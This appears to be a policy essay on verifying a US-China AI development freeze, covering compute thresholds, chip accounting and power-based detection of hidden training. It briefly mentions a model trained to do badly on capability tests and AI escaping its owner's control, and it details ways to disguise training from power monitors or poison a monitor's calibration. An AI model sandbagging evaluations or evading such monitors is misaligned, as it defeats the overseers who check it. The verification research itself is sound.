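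A large training cluster is big enough for outsiders to see, like the production plant, but its purpose is ambiguous, like that of the weapons work, because the chips inside may be training a forbidden model or a permitted one. Inspections are less risky for a state with a free press whose relevant sites belong to civilian companies than for a closed state whose government or army runs them. By that measure, China and Russia risk more from each inspection than the United States and Britain do. But American companies keep very valuable secrets in their data centres, and the US government increasingly relies on those companies.

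Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since written about AI directly in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND. It gives five separate views of the competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look nearly identical, and because it runs through so much of the economy and the armed forces that a thorough inspection would expose unrelated secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

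One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a kind of cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and audit one another. Companies could have commercial reasons to join, since governments are large customers and could shut out those that refused. This might make it easier for states to understand one another's armed forces, but it is an alternative to a limit on AI development, since every member would remain free to train the most capable model it could.

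Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work but think a ban on superintelligence could. Building superintelligence would require the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet because nobody has built it. States could further limit what inspections reveal by keeping training clusters away from the chips that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman also think the danger is so great that states would accept some loss of secrets.

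The two pairs disagree less than they appear to, because Vaynman and Volpe mostly discuss AI in weapons and everyday uses, while Katzke and Futerman discuss only a few enormous training projects. But the case for the narrow ban has weakened since 2024. Katzke and Futerman warned that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less compute, and both trends are now under way. The narrow ban also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from work on the next commercial model, which may use the same chips and many of the same methods.

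### Would a decisive lead rule out any deal?

Some people who favour racing think superintelligence would be too valuable for any government to give up. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the owners of superintelligence to "wield complete dominance" over everyone else. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. On this view, G in the model is enormous, and a government that believed this would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that gave its rival even a small chance of hiding a project until it was finished.

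A large G doesn't by itself rule out a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B had started to arm. A might respond slowly and badly, but no more so than it would have without an agreement. The deal therefore leaves A no worse off militarily, and both sides save the cost of racing for as long as it lasts.

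The proof depends on a perfect inspection that reveals nothing else, and no such inspection exists for AI. Vaynman and Volpe are therefore more cautious about AI than Coe and Vaynman are about arms in general. They think cooperation requires that any secret lead be short and bring only a limited advantage. If a state could gain a large advantage by cheating and use it quickly, other states would find an agreement too dangerous.

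Gan similarly finds that an agreement between two equally capable countries holds only if a country that breaks out needs a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a few weeks' lead were enough, almost no inspection system would work. If the cheating country needed a year's lead, the other would have time to find the project and restart its own.

### The danger to the winner

Katzke and Futerman reply that if superintelligence would let one country disarm the others, as the argument for racing assumes, the others have a strong reason to attack the project before it is complete. These rivals might use cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike and hope to avoid nuclear retaliation. Some strategists would threaten such sabotage to deter countries from starting the project.

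The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was coming, did not know how close it was, or expected to win themselves. If they did not understand, there would be no race. A project that needs huge data centres and thousands of staff is unlikely to stay secret. And if the rivals expected to win, the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Espionage would not help the leader either, because its rivals would either copy the project and erase its lead, or fail and have more reason to attack.

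The winner might also lose control of its AI, and an AI able to defeat every army would then be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. The AI would have to improve very fast to give a decisive lead, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman add that the few people in charge of such a system could overthrow their own government.

These risks make G smaller, because even a successful breakout could end in disaster. Suppose a state would have 3 if caught and 9 if it successfully broke out, so G is 6. If the breakout had a 22% chance of ending in a disaster that left the state with 0, its expected value would fall to about 7 and G to about 4. In the earlier example with one possible cheat, a deal that was impossible would become possible if the chance of detection were at least 0.68. The surplus would probably grow too, since a deal would spare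 both sides some risk of disaster.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which would not produce a trust dilemma.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite poor verification could be enough.

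That result depends almost entirely on valuing racing alone at 2. A government that valued it at 12 would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would need much better verification. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks sensible. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it would go ahead. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% for restraint to look safer.

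### How large are the prize and the danger?

James Fearon, another of the RAND contributors, doubts that the prize is so large. To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or block every one that survived. Either would require thousands of things to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The enemy could add decoys, move its launchers unpredictably or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and Fearon expects nuclear weapons to have the same effect in a world with AGI.

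All four governments have nuclear weapons, so if Fearon is right, each would keep a basic protection even after losing the race. This lowers G, which makes cheating easier to deter, but it also removes some of the fear that would lead a government to make concessions for a deal. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons, which he sees as a possible common interest of the United States and China. He offers no considered view on AI that escapes control, so he does not rebut Katzke and Futerman on that danger.

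Karl Mueller thinks that leaders' beliefs matter more than the technical facts. A government might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. He therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its owner. By that standard, Bessent's remark about there being no day after tomorrow is unhelpful, because it signals to Beijing that Washington thinks the winner will take everything. Mueller also notes that China may not want to stop American progress. It could let the United States do the expensive work first and then copy the results, so spying would suit it better than sabotage.

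The size of the surplus depends on how dangerous racing is. Miles Brundage considers it very dangerous. He expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and thinks competition at this pace leads companies and armies to cut corners. He cites the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all allowed weaker safeguards if competitors dropped theirs. He thinks neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of its AI, just as each wants the other to guard its nuclear weapons well.

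Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty, when nobody knows how close a rival is and each side assumes the worst. She would prefer rapid development that others can follow through published test results and known amounts of compute. Her argument supports sharing information but counts against a freeze, which would prolong the uncertainty. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage's timetable is more accurate, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and governments will have less time to build the trust that her argument requires. A freeze with inspections would also answer part of her objection, since inspectors would reveal how far each side had progressed.

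### What a freeze is worth to the leader and the follower

A freeze at current levels would stop China from catching up and spare the United States from spending more to defend its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and pausing using the gap between competitors, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI and uncertainty about the technology. The leader may pause from a position of strength, but a competitor that is behind is tempted to cut corners on safety to catch up.

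American statements fit only half of this. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", and doubted the talks would be happening if China were as far ahead. But in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A verified freeze would preserve it too, so Trump may expect the lead to grow if the race continues, or he may doubt that China would comply.

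China's response is closer to what the theory predicts for a follower. Its foreign ministry has dismissed calls from American technology leaders to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reported. The same report says that Chinese models are quickly narrowing the gap and that US officials accuse Chinese companies of training them on the outputs of American models. As China catches up, Washington has more reason to want a freeze soon, while Beijing has more reason to wait.

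If both governments are too optimistic about the race, no freeze will satisfy them both. Suppose the total at stake is 10, and Washington expects to get 7 from racing while Beijing expects 4. A deal would have to give them at least 11 between them, and better inspections would not change that. Coe and Vaynman exclude this problem by assuming that both sides know each other's prospects. Real governments don't know this, but exchanging test results might bring their expectations closer together.

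If the United States gave China chips in exchange for a freeze, the chips would also help China cheat. This would raise l, so the United States would need a higher chance of detecting cheating.

The follower also needs to watch the leader more closely than the reverse, because a state closer to the forbidden capability could reach it sooner after breaking the agreement. But the leader has the most valuable methods to steal, and an inspector who learned them could help the follower catch up. The United States, as the leader, would therefore have to accept the most intrusive inspections in the buildings where it has the most to lose. China would need less monitoring for a quick breakout, but its government is more secretive, so Washington would worry more about what China had not declared.

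## Choosing what to limit

What the agreement limits largely determines how intrusive its inspections must be. Negotiators could restrict the compute used to train a model, the number or concentration of chips, the dangerous abilities that models show in tests, or particular military uses. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, because it is the source of the danger, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. They use compute as a stand-in because developers can calculate it in advance.

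### Training compute

A limit on training compute caps the number of operations (FLOP) a developer may use to adjust a model's weights. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² FLOP. They would also forbid more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, because people have already downloaded many of these models and nobody can recall the copies. Before a monitored run, the developer would give access to its code and data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run.

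Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals from 2025 with numerical limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would both ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table shows what these numbers mean in practice, assuming each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 40% of its 16-bit peak.

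| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 42 minutes | 1/50,000 |
| 10²⁴ | About 5 years | 3 days | 1/500 |
| 10²⁵ | About 50 years | 29 days | 1/50 |
| 10²⁷ | About 5,000 years | About 8 years | Twice as much |

The lowest ban is far below the frontier. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. A ban at 10²⁵ would have stopped GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

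But a ban at 10²⁷ would have stopped no training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a run twice the size of Grok 4's would follow within about five months, so some of the leading 2026 models may have passed 10²⁷ without outsiders knowing.

A lower threshold would block more legitimate work. A ban at 10²⁴ would stop companies from training new general-purpose models on anything like today's scale, and the limit on further training would keep them from greatly improving the models they have. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions, such as for safety testing and medical technology. A ban at 10²⁷ would restrict companies much less, since they could still train models as large as any on public record.

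Breaches would be hard to see from outside, so inspectors would have to add up chip use over weeks or months. They would also have to know each model's history, since a developer could stop at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, save the weights and continue training them in what it called a new run. The treaty would therefore need to count all the training that a model and its predecessors had received.

### The number and concentration of chips

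Alongside their training limits, Scher and colleagues would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could secretly complete a 10²² FLOP training run in about 18 days, but a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take about five years. If the cluster used 8-bit arithmetic and ran at half its peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call optimistic, those times would fall to about a week and two years.

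Someone could get around the rule by linking small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, working together without loss of efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. The draft treaty therefore treats chips in different buildings as one cluster if their connection is fast enough or they work on the same job. Real networks would slow the work down, but by how much depends on methods that developers are still improving.

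Miotti et al. and Aguirre both propose limiting processing speed as well as total training compute. Miotti et al. set the speed ceiling at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, roughly the peak of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰. If both figures refer to peak speed and chips run at 40% of it, a developer would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under the lower ceiling and less than ten months under the higher one. Both proposals set the same limit on total training compute, but the lower speed ceiling would leave far more time to catch a violator.

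Under a chip rule, manufacturers could report each chip's serial number, and inspectors could check that the chip had reached its declared site. A breach would show up as a mismatch in the records or as a cluster at an undeclared site. Chips that left the factory before the treaty would be harder to find, particularly in small clusters.

This rule would interfere with fairly little legitimate work. Universities and companies might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A cap on the total number of chips would interfere with much more. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and a cap would hold back hospitals and businesses that only want to run permitted models. Scher and colleagues would still keep a production cap available so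 that no country could stockpile chips for a quick breakout.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b in 2025 as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020. The newer model does much better on a test of general knowledge, as Anson Ho shows in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). A fixed limit on training compute would have applied equally to both models.

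If efficiency keeps improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a rate of about threefold, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

Other estimates differ enormously. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year if the data and model size stay the same. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of about tenfold, but it draws on only a few cases, which range from twofold to 400-fold. It describes its method as "quite unreliable". The highest of these central estimates is about 60-fold,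 from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP buys what 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4's compute) buys today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4-fold | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | 1.5 years |

The estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach holds the data fixed, while MIRI's analysis tracks the model that reached each score with the least training compute, for whatever reason. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the progress. One example is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another. The small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Distillation could become a serious loophole, because companies could use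 models trained before the treaty to produce training data for new models below the limit. Scher and colleagues define a training run as computation that adjusts a model's weights, which seems to leave out the compute the older model uses to generate the data.

A strict cap may also slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that new methods have helped large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain may have been about 20-fold. If so, developers who could not scale up would benefit less from new methods. But the paper's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the lowest threshold proposed for a ban, so negotiators shouldn't rely on this finding.

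Training efficiency also improves in jumps. DeepSeek-V3 was the best open pre-trained model when it came out, and it used a tenth of the compute of the next best, Llama 3, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If a treaty lowered its compute limit by a fixed proportion each year, a jump like this could suddenly leave the limit too high.

Lowering the training limit would require monitoring smaller clusters. With threefold progress a year, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to hold capability steady. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do that much training in 67 days. To keep the original margin of about five years, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop below a single H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) similarly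 concludes that monitoring must cover more and more chips or start out very broad. It adds that AI could make this happen sooner by automating the research.

Politics could also keep an outdated limit in place. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A government that benefited from the outdated limit could refuse. Automatic yearly reductions would avoid this, but the two governments would first have to agree on a rate, and the published estimates leave room for disagreement.

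### Computing spent on running models

A limit on training does not cover the compute used to run a finished model. A company can do more with a permitted model, without further training, by giving it more time on each problem or running many copies at once.

Running AI agents is getting cheaper very quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a difficult science test falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 copies of an AI agent today would pay for about 13,000 next year. Costs would probably fall more slowly under a treaty, because part of the saving comes from new, more efficient models that the treaty might forbid.

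New chips would still bring costs down. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes Epoch AI's calculation that one Nvidia GB300 chip can handle eight times as many agent tasks as an H200, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. The rest of the gain comes from memory, connections between chips and lower-precision arithmetic. (In a check on a real model, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted throughput.) A chip limit in H100-equivalents would miss much of this gain. The parties could add a separate measure of capacity for running models, but a ceiling on it would restrict the everyday use of AI, which most governments want to protect.

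### Capabilities shown in tests

A limit based on tests would apply to what a model can do, however little compute it took to train. The parties would agree on tests of skills such as breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens, and forbid models that scored above some level. In principle this would restrict legitimate work the least, since developers could make harmless models as large as they liked. But some dangerous skills are also useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair it as well as attack it.

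The choice of test would affect which models a limit forbids. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives overall scores from September 2026 of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A ceiling of 165 on the overall score would have forbidden GPT-6 Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, 167 to 164. A government worried about cyberattacks might well want to forbid Fable 5.1 and allow GPT-6 Astra.

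A more serious weakness is that inspectors can test a model only once it exists, and by then someone may have copied the weights. A state could also hide its best model and submit a weaker one, or train a model to do badly on the tests. Scher and colleagues therefore use tests as a supplement. Under their proposal, inspectors could examine a model during a monitored run and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

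In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure, log-perplexity, that might solve part of this problem. It measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and that further transformative abilities are likely between 0.68 and 0.70. Unlike a compute limit, this measure would reflect better algorithms and data. Developers can also track it during training, so inspectors could stop a run at an agreed number.

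Mowshowitz supports the idea but notes that the measure covers only pre-training. Scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training. Companies also divide text into units in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft could publish a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it uses the same method as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test text. American and Chinese inspectors would need a common sample of text that no developer in either country had seen, since a model trained on the sample would score well without being more capable.

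### Particular military uses

A ban on particular uses would list forbidden functions, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have nothing to count. It would not restrict civilian AI, and armed forces would give up only the listed functions. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think-tank CNAS, argues that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that narrow bans may be possible.

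The historical cases in the CNAS study suggest that limits are more likely to hold when they are simple and armies can follow them without losing much. States have kept to the ban on lasers that permanently blind people, partly because it still allows lasers that dazzle them temporarily. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed because navies and air forces found them impractical in wartime. A rule against AI launching nuclear weapons resembles the laser ban, but a rule requiring human approval of every drone strike might collapse as the submarine rules did if the enemy jams radio links or attacks faster than people can respond.

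A breach of a use ban might become visible only when a weapon was used, and perhaps not even then. Discovering it that late may be tolerable for an unlawful drone strike, which the victim can respond to, but it is no help against a superintelligence that nobody can control. A use ban could therefore add to a development limit but not replace it.

### Two tests of whether a limit can work

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies suit arms control better than others. The first factor is how easily a state can tell a rival's military equipment from its civilian equivalent. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a merchant ship lacks, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

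Their second test is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Drones, for example, have many uses, so inspectors at a drone factory could learn secrets about a wide range of weapons and commercial products.

Vaynman and Volpe applied both tests to 24 military technologies. States have found it hardest to limit those that fail both, including drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology. The only agreement on any of these technologies is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in this group, the "dead zone". For such technologies, they suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities.

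A technology can become easier to limit over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

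The case against limiting military AI is strong, but it only partly applies to a training cap. Because the cap would apply to every developer, inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was military. They would still have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted computing, which is also difficult but might become easier if companies trained models at separate sites.

Vaynman and Volpe excluded microprocessors and other components from their cases, so they did not test limits on chips. They expect that most of the technologies they excluded would fail both tests, and note that no international agreement limits them. But AI chips do fairly well on the first test if the question is whether inspectors can recognise them. According to Scher and colleagues, AI chips differ from phone chips in having large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits. AI chips do badly on the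 second test because the same data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and an army. Warships and combat aircraft have similar results on the two tests, and states have often limited them by relying on their own intelligence services or restricting where inspectors could go.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their large warships. The treaty capped tonnage and named the ships each country had to scrap. It provided for no inspectors. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers reported on their progress. Coe and Vaynman quote a British Admiralty assessment that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but an excess that small hardly mattered. The agreement and a later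 treaty signed in London held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would expose its military weaknesses.

The treaty worked because governments chose to limit something large, slow to build and easy to count. The biggest data centres fit that description, but training runs do not. A training cap that did not limit chip stocks would be more like the failed limits on aircraft, since a country could switch its chips from permitted work to forbidden training much faster than a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. A naval-style AI agreement would therefore have to limit large clusters. The parties would also have to revise it far more often than a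 naval treaty, because a cluster of a given size becomes several times as powerful every year, unlike a battleship of a given tonnage.

### The objection that AI cannot be counted

Some critics think that even this would fail. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) They argue that AI is a general capability, and that the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. In their view, countries are really competing over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and neither inspections nor ceilings can control any of these.

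The objection is convincing against a limit on military uses, and partly convincing against a limit based on tests. It is much weaker against a limit on chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and a treaty could require owners to declare the rest.

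Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny chips to China and Russia, including those "already in the wild", and they describe smuggling cases to show how badly current controls work. Export controls can be useful even if some chips get through, because they still slow a rival down. A treaty can tolerate fewer missing chips, and the number depends on its compute threshold. Suppose inspectors accounted for 99% of a country's million H100s. The missing 10,000 could reach a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight years, but one of 10²⁴ in three days.

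## Checking declared data centres

Inspectors cannot judge how a country uses its chips until they know how many it has and where they are. Each government would therefore start by declaring the type, serial number, owner and location of every AI chip the agreement covers. Inspectors would check that declaration, follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and then monitor what the chips do.

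The first step needs very little technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access.

### Keeping a balance of chips

The closest precedent is the nuclear accounting system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States report their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the reports with plant records and their own measurements. The basic sum for each plant is:

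missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The same calculation works for chips. Suppose a site declares 2,000 H100s in January, receives 500 more, ships 100 to another site and has 2,380 in June. Twenty are missing, which is more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow in an unmonitored cluster. Inspectors would look for them in repair and disposal records and at the site that received the shipment.

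A country could also leave whole sites out of its declaration, and the sums for the declared sites would still balance. To detect this, inspectors would compare the country's declared chip total with manufacturers' and sellers' records. Epoch AI has traced most frontier chips to an owner, even though it has no power to demand sales records. Inspectors with that power should do better, though resale and smuggling would leave gaps in the records.

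Chips are easier to count than uranium, which often comes as powder or gas that nobody can measure exactly. But to make a bomb from declared uranium, a state has to remove the material or process it further, and either step changes the inventory that inspectors check, whereas a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack. A perfect count of chips is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance than a perfect count of uranium, and inspectors also have to monitor how the chips are used.

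China already has some experience of such inspections. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how IAEA inspectors work there alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both bodies belong to Party-led ministries, so they are not independent, but the essay presents the arrangement as a useful precedent for AI. This precedent concerns civil nuclear power, though, and China might be less willing to admit inspectors to data centres that its armed forces also use.

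### From the factory to the rack

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list TSMC and three makers of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processors to memory. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would record each chip at fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop production.

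Of these companies, only Micron is based in one of the four countries, so the four governments would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. This could change if weaker chips became enough to violate the agreement.

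Future chips could help prove their location. A chip would answer a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its answer with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and they say the method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

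### One training run under inspection

Suppose a company has declared 2,000 H100s at one site. Under the thresholds that Scher and colleagues propose, it gets permission for a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the amount at which training is forbidden. The run takes 1,000 of the chips about two weeks, at 40% of their peak speed. The other 1,000 chips run existing models for customers. Inspectors need to confirm that the site is doing this work and nothing else.

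| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Works with existing chips? | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Chips stay in place, and idle ones stay off | What a running chip is calculating | Yes | Ready if governments grant access |
| Power measurements | Activity that looks like training or differs from declared work | Which model is training, or exactly how much computing took place | Yes | Tests on single chips and simulations of whole sites |
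| Network taps | Whether traffic matches declared work | Hidden work whose results stay inside | Yes | Designs and an early pilot |
| Signed records from chips | Which software ran on which chip | Anything reliable, if someone has compromised the chip | Partly | Basic features are on sale, but not ones that could withstand a hostile state |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared steps produce the claimed result | Other work at the site | Yes, with a separate trusted data centre | Research methods and an early pilot |

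Resident inspectors could confirm that the company uses only 1,000 chips for the run, and that nobody adds cables or carries out storage drives. But they could not tell by looking at a rack whether its chips were training a model or running one for customers. If the other methods left too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. A complete halt is much easier to verify than a cap, because inspectors don't have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing.

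### Power measurements

Training repeats a cycle of calculation and weight updates, which leaves a pattern in a chip's power use. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power use while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

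Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had no earlier examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth, which was the hardest to detect, updated only a small set of weights and mixed these updates with ordinary inference. The software detected it 48–88% of the time at first, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule that looked for the brief dip in power at each update. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheat who escaped detection would still need more time or more chips.

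Inspectors might not know every way to disguise prohibited work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. On one H200 GPU, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

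That false-alarm rate would be a problem on a large site. If each of the 2,000 chips had its own monitor with the same rate, the monitors would raise about 5,500 false alarms a day. Inspectors could investigate only when many chips raised alarms together, since large training runs use many chips. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which needs explaining but does not prove a violation.

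The company could also sabotage the monitor while inspectors were setting it up. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level was enough to hide one form of secret training completely. The monitor raised no alarm, just as it would at a site that followed the rules. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with training that closely resembled permitted work.

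A power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive than a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using a meter to detect this rhythm in the building's power use. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter detected at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93–267% more compute for the same result. No one has confirmed these figures at a real data centre.

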